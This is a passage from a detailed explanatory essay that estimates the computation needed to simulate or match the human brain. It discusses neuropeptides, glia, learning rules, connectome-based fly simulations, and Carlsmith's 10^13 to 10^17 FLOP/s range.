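A simulation can also treat a neuropeptide as a shared concentration instead of a message to each cell. If it divides the brain's volume of about 1.3 litres into cubes 0.1 mm across and tracks 100 neuropeptides in each, it has 1.3 × 10^11 concentrations to update. Ten updates a second, with ten operations each to cover release, decay and spread into neighbouring cubes, take 1.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. Letting each neuron respond to ten neuropeptides at the same rate, with two operations for each, adds 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The total is about 7 per cent of the lowest figure for a brain of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The assumptions are rough, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of more than ten before neuropeptides made up most of the computation. That could be the case if neuropeptides carry precise messages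 over very short distances.

Glia take part in signalling as well. The best evidence concerns astrocytes, which wrap around synapses and have many metabotropic receptors of their own. Mu and colleagues reported in 2019 that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the fish's actions are failing, and then make it change its behavior. In *Norepinephrine signals through astrocytes to modulate synapses* (2025), Lefton and colleagues found in mouse tissue that norepinephrine, a neuromodulator involved in alertness, weakened synapses by acting on astrocytes and not directly on neurons. When they removed the astrocytes' receptors for it, the effect disappeared. So astrocytes matter, but Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect that they add little computation:

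- The brain has about as many glia as neurons, not ten times as many as scientists once thought, so an equal amount of computation per cell would at most double the total.
- Some astrocytes respond within about 120 ms, but many of their signals take seconds.
- By one estimate, a non-neuronal cell uses about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron.

Against this, he cites an estimate that one human astrocyte may influence two million synapses. That number can't be typical of astrocytes, which make up at least a fifth of glia, or about 17 billion cells. At two million synapses each, they would cover more than 30 times as many synapses as the brain contains.

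### Counting proteins and reactions

The highest estimates come from counting molecules. Dettmers listed changes in proteins and gene activity among his omissions without putting a number on them, but Thagard had already estimated their contribution in 2002, in reply to Kurzweil. A typical cell contains about a billion protein molecules. Thagard proposed counting each as a processor, and multiplied a billion by 100 billion neurons to get 10^17. He then supposed that a neuron that secretes hormones can influence a million others, and multiplied by that number to get 10^23 calculations per second.

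Thagard's first multiplication is wrong. A billion times 100 billion is 10^20, not 10^17, so his method should have given 10^26. Nobody seems to have corrected the error at the time. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation lists his estimate with both the 10^17 proteins and the final 10^23.

Even with the slip corrected, the estimate isn't usable, because it doesn't include how often each protein performs a calculation. Multiplying a number of proteins by a number of neurons does not give calculations *per second*. The factor of a million is also unjustified, since a protein inside one neuron doesn't have a separate connection to a million other neurons. Thagard allows that counting each protein as a processor may not be legitimate, and says that models of the mind do not all have to be molecular.

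A simulation also doesn't need to follow identical molecules one by one. By Thagard's figures, a cell has about 10,000 kinds of protein, so tracking the amount of each kind in 100 billion neurons takes 10^15 numbers. Updating each number ten times a second, with ten operations per update, would take 10^17 FLOP/s, a billionth of the corrected 10^26.

That calculation treats each neuron as a well-stirred bag, though, and where a reaction happens can matter as much as where a synapse sits. Sandberg and Bostrom allow for location by dividing the brain into 10^16 compartments. To simulate its metabolism, they assume 100 substances in each compartment, 10,000 time steps a second and 1,000 operations per substance per step:

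10^16 × 10^2 × 10^4 × 10^3 = 10^25 FLOP/s

Adding proteins raises this to 10^26, and adding the different states of protein complexes raises it to 10^27. They call the underlying numbers "quite debatable". These figures estimate the computation needed to emulate a brain, and nobody has shown that reproducing a brain's abilities requires simulating its metabolism in such detail. Carlsmith mentions an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, where participants mostly expected that a level of detail between a network of spiking neurons and the full metabolism would be enough.

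The neuroscientist Upinder Bhalla gives a far lower estimate, although he thinks that chemistry matters a great deal. *Molecular computation in neurons* (Bhalla, 2014) describes "an enormous and largely hidden layer of molecular computation", part of which determines whether a neuron stores a memory of a particular pattern of input. According to Carlsmith, Bhalla puts this chemistry at about a million computations a second per neuron. For 86 billion neurons, that is 8.6 × 10^16 a second, or about 10^17.

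Bhalla's figure of a million chemical computations per second per neuron is 200 times the number of floating-point operations per second needed to simulate a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, but slightly less than a Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron needs by Izhikevich's count. A chemical computation isn't necessarily one floating-point operation. If each took ten, the total for the whole brain would be nearly 10^18 FLOP/s.

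### Do slow processes need fewer updates?

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^25 depends heavily on the time step. They update the amount of every substance 10,000 times a second, as often as the voltage, although many of these amounts take seconds to change noticeably. Ten updates a second would lower the total to 10^22. The slower a process is, the less often a simulation has to calculate it. Carlsmith relies on this timescale argument, which he finds suggestive but not airtight, for much of his conclusion that chemical signals other than ordinary neurotransmitters add little to the total.

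The argument is strongest for the growth of new connections. In adult mice, Zuo and colleagues found that 3 to 5 per cent of dendritic spines appeared or disappeared over two weeks. If 5 per cent of 10^15 human synapses formed anew every two weeks, about 4 × 10^7 would form each second. Even at a million operations each, that would take only 4 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

But a slow result can depend on hidden fast steps. In notes that Open Philanthropy published, Marblestone gives the example of a learning rule that strengthens a synapse if the neurons on both sides were active and dopamine was present within about three seconds. The dopamine may arrive long after the spikes, so the synapse needs some chemical "flag" to record them. The synapse's strength changes slowly, but the flag has to respond to individual spikes, and some forms of learning depend on spike timing to within a few milliseconds.

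How much computation this adds depends on whether a simulation has to update the flags continuously. Reducing every flag each millisecond takes one multiplication per synapse, or 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. But if a flag fades at a known rate, the program can leave it unchanged until the next spike arrives, then calculate in one step how far it has faded. It can also postpone the change in the synapse's strength, which has no effect between spikes. If these updates take 20 operations per event, they add 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

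The shortcut fails if the hidden variables affect one another in ways that no simple formula describes. A program would then have to step through the reactions at every synapse, and each extra operation per millisecond would add another 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Marblestone doubts that synapses are that complicated, because each has room for only a limited number of mechanisms, all of them noisy. He would find thousands of operations per spike very strange, and his best guess is 10 to 100. He acknowledges that researchers can't yet observe most of what happens inside a synapse, and that many slow processes together could still require a lot of computation.

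Marder questions the division between fast and slow processes. She told Carlsmith that it comes partly from the limits of experiments and simulations, and that the two kinds of process interact in real neurons. A program can run them at different speeds only if it passes results between them often enough.

### The computation that learning adds

Most of this chemistry would enter an estimate through learning, since many neuromodulators help determine which synapses change. Nobody knows what learning rule the brain follows, so Carlsmith compares several candidates, relying mostly on conversations with experts.

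| Learning rule | How it works | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rule | changes a synapse according to activity on both sides, sometimes together with a reward signal | 3 to 5 operations per update |
| Gradient descent | works out how each synapse contributed to an error and adjusts it | about 2 times that of a network that doesn't learn |
| Node perturbation | makes random changes and keeps those that bring reward | less than 2 times |
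| Synapses with many internal variables | store memories at several speeds | very roughly 2 to 30 times |
| Second-order gradient descent | also takes into account how the slope of the error changes | grows much faster than the network |

Artificial neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, and neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain learns in a similar way. Node perturbation takes less arithmetic per step but probably needs more experience than people get. Only the second-order methods would change the estimate drastically, and neither Carlsmith nor Marblestone knew of a proposal for how neurons could implement them.

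Benna and Fusi proposed the synapses with internal variables to solve a problem with simpler rules, under which a synapse that changes easily enough to learn well also lets new memories overwrite old ones. Several linked variables that change at different speeds let one synapse learn new memories and keep old ones. This kind of argument could justify a higher estimate, because it starts from something the brain does and shows that a simpler model fails at it. But when Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 such variables to each synapse of an artificial network, the running time rose by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.

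Carlsmith concludes that 1 to 100 operations per synaptic event probably cover learning, so his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s doesn't change. He finds some support in Lennie's estimate that more than half of the cortex's energy goes to maintaining resting voltages and producing spikes, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else. This is weak evidence, because a reaction that uses very little energy can still take a lot of arithmetic to simulate.

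The multiples in the table also depend on what the brain adjusts. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. A neuron has far more ion channels than synapses, so even a simple rule that adjusted each channel separately could need much more computation than the table implies.

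## Do networks of integrate-and-fire neurons behave like real circuits?

Single-neuron tests can show what an integrate-and-fire model gets wrong, but not whether those errors average out or build up when many neurons are connected. Researchers can test this best in the fruit fly, because they have mapped nearly all the connections in its nervous system and can switch many of its neurons on with light. In the fly, very simple model neurons correctly predict which cells drive some behaviors. The evidence from the mammalian cortex is more limited.

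### Predicting which neurons make a fly feed

The strongest result comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They used a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and the synapses between them, to build a network of 127,400 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons covering the adult fly's central brain. All the neurons have the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant, and differ only in their connections. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the neurotransmitter, which software inferred from microscope images, determines whether it excites or inhibits.

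Every number in the neuron model comes from earlier work except the weight of a single synapse, which the researchers set at 0.275 mV. One spike through one synapse raises the voltage by much less than this, at most about 0.04 mV, because the input fades with a time constant of 5 ms while the membrane responds with a time constant of 20 ms. The threshold is 7 mV above rest, so a single spike can make the next neuron fire only if at least about 160 synapses connect the two.

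To make a prediction, the researchers made a group of sensory neurons in the model fire at a chosen rate and recorded which other neurons responded. When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 200 times a second, 455 neurons responded, including MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 responded in every run, but it responded in only one of 100 runs after the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths.

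They then tested the model against living flies. In the largest test, they used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types it predicted would have no effect, four moved the proboscis. The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting no effect would have been right 87 per cent of the time. The model's more impressive result was finding 10 of those 14 types with only one false positive.

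Shiu and colleagues report that 91 per cent of the 164 predictions they tested were correct, or 84 per cent without the 106 cell types. Some of the correct predictions were unexpected. Earlier work had suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e helps attract flies to salt, but the model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, and they did. In the circuit for grooming the antennae, one group of touch-sensitive neurons has 78 synapses onto a neuron that triggers grooming. The model nevertheless predicted that the group would barely activate this neuron, because in the model the group also excites inhibitory cells that cancel its direct effect. Calcium imaging confirmed that the activation was weak.

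The model leaves out dendrites, electrical synapses, neuropeptides, neurons that signal without spikes, and internal states such as hunger. It also has no spontaneous activity, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect. This probably explains why the model was wrong about two inhibitory cell types in the screen. It was also wrong about the Usnea cell type. Disabling a gene that these cells need to process neuropeptides changed the flies' feeding in the same way as silencing the cells, which suggests that Usnea acts through neuropeptides.

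The model makes coarse predictions about which neurons respond and which of those make a motor neuron fire, and Shiu and colleagues do not expect its firing rates to be accurate. For short pathways from a sense organ to a muscle, the wiring seems to determine much of the result, and a crude neuron model is good enough to predict it. This is only weak evidence about the cortex, whose pyramidal cells are much larger and take part in long chains of feedback.

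### Virtual flies

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems drew wide attention with a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to groom itself and then eats. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Human Progress' *The first multi behavior brain upload* reports that the underlying brain model predicted motor behavior with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure seems to come from the screen of 106 cell types, in which always answering "no" would have been 87 per cent accurate. Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

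Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The brain is the model by Shiu, who now works at Eon, and the body is NeuroMechFly, a published physics simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 ms, the program passes sensory events to the brain model and reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body. The team chose by hand which of these neurons control turning, speed and grooming, and how strongly. The commands go to separate controllers that had already learned to imitate a real fly's walking. The brain model can make the fly turn or groom, but it does not produce the steps. Its visual neurons are also active, but Eon calls them somewhat "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does.

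Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Bingni Brunton, John Tuthill and their colleagues at the University of Washington linked the connectome of the worm *C. elegans* to a simulated fly body. They used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the fly walked realistically. The trained network can produce realistic walking whatever the connectome contributes, so the walking is not evidence that the neuron model is right. Shiu accepted that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it an embodied model.

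After researchers released the connectome of a male fly's whole nervous system, more such videos followed, including one of a fly playing the video game Beat Saber. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose source he could find and concluded that most do not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly, for example, had been overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw.

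In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of a trained interface by training nothing. They simulated 172,433 neurons from a female fly's brain and nerve cord with Shiu's parameters, and connected them to the NeuroMechFly body with two fixed rules. Twenty simulated flies searched nine arenas for 32 odor sources behind walls and reached 95 per cent of them. When the researchers rewired the network at random, keeping the number and sign of every neuron's connections, the flies reached 18 per cent.

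The behavior depends on the wiring, but the network contributes less to the navigation than these figures suggest. One of the fixed rules calculates a turn by comparing the odor on the fly's left and right, then multiplies the turn by a single number from the network. That number measures whether the mushroom body, the insect's center for learning about odors, favors approach or avoidance. In a smaller arena, flies without a mushroom body found none of the three sources. When the researchers set the number by hand to about its normal value, the same flies found all three. Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the system in *The cyborg fly* and also traced the navigation to the hand-written rule.

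Minnick and colleagues' tests outside the body reveal more about the neuron model. They drove 15 pathways whose role in behavior is known, with criteria written down beforehand, and seven passed. A pathway generally worked if it supplied at least 2 per cent of its target's input. Several of the failures have a known cause:

- The giant fiber, a neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump, did not activate its motor neuron. In a real fly electrical synapses help to connect the two, but the connectome does not record them. A connection added by hand restored the pathway.
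- Some steering neurons work by reducing the activity of the legs' motor neurons, and a silent network has no activity to reduce. The effect appeared when every neuron received a weak random background input.
- An odor activated 68 per cent of the Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons, compared with 5 to 10 per cent in a real fly. Weakening one class of synapse to 15 per cent of its assumed strength brought the figure down to about 6 per cent.

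All three repairs change the connections or the background activity and leave the integrate-and-fire neuron unchanged. The researchers did not try adding dendrites, so their results can't rule out that dendrites matter too.

The quality of the map also matters a lot. When sugar neurons fire 200 times a second, MN9 fires about 93 times a second in Shiu's network but only 1.9 times a second in Minnick's. Both networks use the same neuron equations and parameters, so most of this gap presumably comes from differences between the two flies and in how software detected their synapses.

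Muñoz Arias simulated the nervous systems of a female and a male fly, using about 160,000 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons for each. Sugar made both extend the proboscis in every run, and pushing a leg joint activated motor neurons that resisted the push. But neither network could hold the body upright or coordinate six legs. The leg circuits produced a rhythm in at most 5 per cent of 4,320 runs. The same circuits did oscillate, 11 to 14 times a second, in a model that gave each neuron a smoothly varying firing rate and received a smooth command from the brain. The choice of neuron model may well have changed the result here, but the model that worked has no spikes, so its success doesn't support adding biological detail to each neuron.

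### The same cortex with detailed and simple neurons

The most direct comparison of neuron models in a mammal comes from the Allen Institute. *Towards multipurpose bio-realistic models of cortical circuits* (Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues, 2020) describes two simulated versions of the mouse's primary visual cortex, each with 230,000 neurons. Both use measured connection probabilities, synaptic strengths and delays, and receive simulated signals from the part of the brain that relays visual input to the cortex.

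The core of the detailed version contains about 51,000 compartmental cells, drawn from more than 100 models of individual neurons (Billeh, Gratiy and colleagues, 2018, *Building and simulating a biophysically detailed network model*). The cells around the core are simple integrate-and-fire neurons. For the other version, Billeh, Cai and colleagues (2019, *Systematic integration of experimental data in biologically realistic models*) fitted generalised leaky integrate-and-fire neurons to the same recordings as the detailed cells.

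The full results appeared in the journal *Neuron* in 2020. With identical wiring, the compartmental and point-neuron versions produced similar distributions of firing rates when they processed visual stimuli. Only the compartmental version can also predict the weak electric fields that experimenters can record in the tissue around neurons. Currents flowing in and out along a neuron's dendrites create these fields, and a point neuron has no spatial structure from which to calculate them.

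Two features of the study weaken the similarity in firing rates as evidence for point neurons. The researchers adjusted connection strengths until the networks' activity resembled recordings from mice, which could hide differences between the neuron models. More importantly, the compartmental cells had voltage-dependent channels only in the cell body, so their passive dendrites could not produce dendritic spikes. The comparison therefore shows that a point neuron can replace a cell with passive dendrites without much effect on firing rates, but it doesn't test the dendritic computation that critics of simple models have in mind.

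An earlier study did include active dendrites. In *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models* (2016), Christian Rössert and colleagues started from the Blue Brain Project's detailed model of about 31,000 neurons in a small piece of rat cortex. They moved all the synapses to the cell bodies, filtered the synaptic currents to imitate how dendrites delay and weaken signals, and replaced each cell with a fitted integrate-and-fire neuron. Activity died away slightly faster in the simplified network than in the original, but otherwise the two agreed well in a range of simulated experiments.

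Rössert and colleagues fitted the simple neurons around one state of activity, chosen to resemble that of a living brain. The agreement might not hold if that state changed a lot, for example if strong, clustered input set off many more dendritic spikes. Both networks were models, so if dendrites did less in the detailed one than they do in real cortex, the comparison would underestimate how much the simple neurons leave out.

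### Simple neurons that perform tasks

A network can be useful without copying a real circuit. Chris Eliasmith and colleagues at the University of Waterloo demonstrated this with Spaun, described in *A Large-Scale Model of the Functioning Brain* (2012). Spaun has 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. It takes a small image as input and writes its answers with a simulated arm. It can perform eight tasks, including copying a handwritten digit, remembering a list, counting, and completing a pattern like those in intelligence tests. It recognised about 94 per cent of handwritten digits, compared with roughly 98 per cent for people.

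Spaun's designers gave it most of its abilities by specifying what each group of neurons should represent and calculating the connection strengths needed for the required operations. Spaun therefore shows that simple spiking neurons can perform these tasks, which are easy by current standards, but it doesn't show that the brain performs them the same way.

Eliasmith, Jan Gosmann and Xuan Choo replaced some of the simple neurons with compartmental ones in *BioSpaun* (2016), a later version of Spaun. The model recognised digits, remembered lists and counted about as well as before, though this may only be because the designers had planned the network around simple neurons. The added detail let them simulate a drug that blocks sodium channels and observe how the model's behavior changed. They could not have done this with integrate-and-fire neurons, which have no sodium channels to block.

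Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that only a few biological details determine which algorithms the brain uses. They point to successful models made only of point neurons and connection weights, such as models of how animals keep track of their heading and how dopamine neurons respond to reward. They suspect that dendrites, ion channels and even spikes matter less in the cases known so far. But they call their thesis "a long way from substantiated". Their examples come mostly from functions that scientists can define precisely, whereas researchers often don't know what task the brain is solving in vision.

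### Why size proves little

In 2009 a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation larger than a cat's cortex. *The Cat Is Out of the Bag* described the simulation, which had 1.6 billion point neurons and nearly 9 trillion synapses. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to journalists. He called the announcement a publicity stunt and objected that the neurons had no branches or detailed ion channels. He argued that connecting a billion such points required a big computer but no understanding of the brain.

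In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung gives a calmer assessment. He writes that Blue Brain's model neurons were more faithful to real ones than IBM's, and that IBM's were more realistic than the simplest model, in which a neuron takes a weighted vote of its inputs. But there is plenty of evidence that even this simplest model approximates many neurons well, although it fails badly for some.

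Markram was right that the simulation's size did not make it a cat's brain. IBM's network didn't behave like a cat, and nobody had measured the individual connections it would need to do so. His objection to the model neurons was weaker, because their lack of detail doesn't prove that they function differently from real ones. Markram later co-authored the 2016 study in which point neurons reproduced most of the activity of Blue Brain's own network.

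Simulations have since reached the number of neurons in a human brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2024), from Fudan University, describes a network of 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The large-scale connections come from brain scans, which show bundles of fibers between regions but not individual synapses. The network has about 560 synapses per neuron, roughly half of Kurzweil's low figure of 1,000.

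In 2025 a team led by Tadashi Yamazaki and Anton Arkhipov simulated fewer neurons in more detail. Their model of the whole mouse cortex had 9 million compartmental neurons and ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. This was a great technical achievement, but the model lacked learning and neuromodulation, and the team did not show that it could do anything a mouse does.

*Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a hobbyist's simulation of the male fly's whole nervous system on an ordinary PC.

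| Simulation | Neuron model | Neurons | Connections | Hardware | Time to simulate one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2009 | Point neurons | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion synapses | Blue Gene/P supercomputer, 147,456 processors | hundreds of seconds |
| Spaun, 2012 | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 2.5 million | billions of synapses | conventional computer | about 2.5 hours |
| Fudan, 2024 | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion synapses | 14,012 graphics processors | roughly 65 to 120 seconds |
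| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Compartmental | 9 million | 26 billion synapses | Fugaku supercomputer | about 32 seconds |
| *Fly Rig Anatomy*, 2026 | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 166,700 | 25.6 million connected pairs | one consumer graphics card | 0.7 seconds |

Of these networks, Spaun performs the widest range of cognitive tasks, though it has about 1/34,000 as many neurons as the Fudan network. It can do so because its designers knew what they wanted each group of neurons to do.

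The speeds are also a poor guide to how much arithmetic the models need. The fly simulation uses steps of 0.1 ms. At about six operations per neuron per step, 166,700 neurons need about 10^10 FLOP/s to run in real time. The graphics card can perform about 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, so updating the neurons uses less than a thousandth of its capacity, even at nearly one and a half times real speed. Delivering spikes takes some additional arithmetic, but much of the time is presumably spent moving data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the speed of communication between processors are also now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains.

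Even detailed models are hard to compare with one another because their software and hardware vary so much. Bossard and colleagues cite a compartmental model of part of the rat cortex that takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, which is about 860 times slower than real time. That model is far smaller than the mouse cortex model run on Fugaku.

### A good fit with the wrong parameters

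After the Fudan group adjusted the strengths of its network's synapses to fit a person's brain scans, the simulated scan signals correlated closely with the real ones. But such a match is hard to interpret because very different parameters can produce the same activity, which is known as the identification problem.

Even in a single leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, different parameter values can produce the same behavior. The voltage depends on resistance, capacitance and input current only through the products R·I and R·C, the second of which is the time constant τ. Suppose a model's resistance is twice the true value, while its input currents and capacitance are half the true values. The errors cancel, and the model produces the same voltages and spikes as the real neuron. With 20 mV of drive and a threshold of 15 mV, as in the earlier example, both fire about 36 times a second.

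Suppose a chemical signal closes a fifth of the real neuron's leak channels. Its resistance rises by a quarter, and it fires about 44 times a second. The model starts with half as much leak, so losing the same amount raises its resistance by two thirds, and it fires about 50 times a second. No recording made before the chemical signal arrived, however long, could have revealed the error.

In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar used an artificial "teacher" network to stand in for a brain and trained a "student" network to reproduce its output. They gave the student the teacher's exact wiring but not the properties of the teacher's neurons. The student could often learn the teacher's task even though its neurons behaved quite differently from the teacher's. A model with a complete connectome can therefore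 produce the right output without the right neural activity.

Recording a small subset of the teacher's neurons helped a lot. When the student also had to match their activity, it could often predict the activity of the rest. This is encouraging for brain simulation, but a student can predict activity correctly without having the teacher's parameters. The teacher's and student's neurons also followed the same kind of equation, while a real brain's neurons may not follow the model's equations. If they don't, flexible parameters can partly compensate for a mechanism that the model lacks.

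Neither a good fit nor a poor one is therefore enough to show whether integrate-and-fire neurons are adequate. A poor fit may result from wrong parameters. For example, the model of the fly's odor network activated ten times too many Kenyon cells, but changing the strength of one class of synapse brought the number close to normal.

Experiments that interfere with a brain can distinguish between some explanations that recordings alone cannot. Shiu's predictions are valuable because the researchers tested them by activating or silencing particular neurons in living flies. Comparisons with whole-brain signals are much weaker tests. Bossard and colleagues point out that a match at that scale does not identify a unique molecular cause.

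### The worm that nobody has fully simulated

*C. elegans* shows how much a lack of data can hold back simulation even when computing power is plentiful. Simulating the worm's 302 neurons, each with 1,000 compartments containing Hodgkin-Huxley channels, would take about 3.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s by Izhikevich's count, roughly a fiftieth of what the graphics card in the fly simulation can do.

*The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me* lists attempts to simulate the worm *C. elegans* that go back to about 1997. In 2024, researchers at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Peking University published one of the most detailed, a model of the worm's nervous system connected to a simulated body and environment. The model includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. The simulated worm can only zigzag forward and, unlike real worms, doesn't learn.

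The missing information includes the strengths of the synapses, the properties of individual neurons, and how neuropeptides carry signals outside the wiring. Many of the worm's neurons also signal through gradual changes in voltage instead of spikes, so a standard integrate-and-fire model would not suit them even if its parameters were accurate. Zanichelli and colleagues describe proposals to fill these gaps by systematically activating neurons with light and measuring how the others respond.

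## Does leaving out biological detail make the estimate too low?

Whether leaving out biological detail makes the estimate too low depends on what the estimate is for. A model of *C. elegans* without neuropeptides is an incomplete copy of the worm, but a program might steer a simulated worm towards food well without them. Arguments about the brain's "computing power" often confuse emulation estimates, task-performance estimates, and the least computation with which any program could perform the brain's tasks.

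Leaving out a process always lowers an emulation estimate, because the emulation has to compute that process. For example, an emulation at the level of proteins has to include the proteins even if they don't contribute to thinking. Leaving out a process makes a task-performance estimate too low only if the process contributes to the tasks and no calculation requiring less computation could make the same contribution.

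Locusts, for example, have a neuron that helps them jump out of the way of approaching objects. According to Carlsmith, researchers think that electrical processes in its dendrites and cell body calculate logarithms, products and sums. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron only adds up its inputs, so it couldn't do the same job. But a computer can do the calculation directly, without simulating any ion channels. If the logarithm takes ten operations and the multiplication and addition take one each, the calculation takes 12 operations, or 12,000 FLOP/s if the computer repeats it every millisecond. Adding that to the plain model's 5,000 FLOP/s roughly triples the total, whereas a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron would need 240 times as much computation as the plain model.

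Studying the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough without showing how little would do. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river. If it has 100,000, then 100,000 is enough to build a bridge there, but a better design might need far fewer. Paul Christiano expects the sufficient and minimum amounts of computation to be close for at least some tasks, because he thinks the brain performs some tasks with nearly maximal efficiency while using most of its resources.

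An estimate can also be high enough even if the neuron model behind it is wrong. Suppose a network of integrate-and-fire neurons needs 10^15 FLOP/s and turns out to be unable to do what a brain does. A different program might still do it on the same computer. To prove that 10^15 FLOP/s is too low, a critic would have to rule out every program that could run on that computer, and nobody knows how to do that. Proving that it is enough would require producing a program that works.

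But matching a brain's behavior without its mechanisms has limits. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will probably invent one. A faithful emulation of the writer's brain would recall the real memory or report that there was none.

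### Totals at different levels of detail

Carlsmith scales several neuron models up to 10^11 neurons. The table gives his rounded totals, which cover each neuron's own updates.

| Model of each neuron | Operations | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 per ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley point neuron | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
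| Seven-layer network imitating one cell | about 10^7 per ms | 10^21 |
| Detailed compartmental model | perhaps 10^10 per ms | 10^24 |

The jump from 10^17 to 10^21 FLOP/s is due more to the inefficiency of the seven-layer network than to the biology of the cell. The smallest branched version of the Expressive Leaky Memory neuron imitates the same cell as well as that network does, and would need about 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

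The last row is the least reliable, and Carlsmith calls it especially rough. He multiplied the seven-layer network's arithmetic by about 1,000 because the network had run about 2,000 times as fast as the compartmental simulation, but running speed is a poor guide to how much arithmetic a model needs. Simulating 1,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments per neuron would bring the total to about 10^20 by Izhikevich's count, or more with finer time steps.

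Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives a much wider range of estimates, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of the activity of neuron populations to 10^43 for one that follows the random behavior of single molecules. They put a network of spiking neurons at 10^18 and a simulation that includes metabolism at 10^25. In a 2018 video, Henry Markram estimated that a real-time molecular simulation of the brain would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

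These figures don't contradict one another, because they estimate the computation needed for different purposes. Only someone who thinks the brain's abilities depend on the behavior of single molecules has a reason to use 10^43 as an estimate of the computation needed to match the brain's task performance.

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s for spiking neurons looks high compared with the roughly 10^15 FLOP/s that 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire neurons need, including their synaptic additions. The main reason seems to be that they count operations for every synapse at every time step, even when no spike arrives. Carlsmith notes that their usual method would multiply 10^15 entities, presumably synapses, by 10 operations and 1,000 time steps a second. That gives 10^19, so their estimate also looks inconsistent with their own method. A program that skips synapses with no incoming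 spike avoids nearly all of that arithmetic. IBM's simulation of 1.6 billion neurons updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when spikes arrived.

### How Carlsmith reached his range

Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough for any cognitive task the human brain can perform, such as reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature*. He gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, in which he examines the brain's mechanisms and considers how detailed a model of them must be to perform these tasks.

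He starts from the premise that a process inside a cell can affect a task only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that turns incoming signals into the right outgoing ones can therefore leave out everything else in the cell, including a great deal of chemistry that only keeps it alive. The dispute over dendrites is about how complicated the rule connecting inputs to outputs is, which this argument does not settle.

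He allows 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the effects of spikes at synapses, and the same range for deciding when each neuron fires. He allows at most another 10^17 FLOP/s for learning, and expects other signals to add too little to change the range.

The similar ranges don't corroborate one another. Carlsmith says that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent". He started with one operation per synaptic event, allowed up to 100 to cover complications, and observed that various neuron models and learning rules fit within that range. The top of the range is therefore a generous allowance rather than a measured limit. Forty of the 100 operations come from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate for the rise and decay of current at a synapse.

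Carlsmith's other methods provide only loose checks. One scales up from the retina, but its results span eight orders of magnitude, so it can't rule out much. His shorter account, Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, says that the whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times as large as the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up Moravec's estimate for the retina by these factors gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the brain. Deep networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

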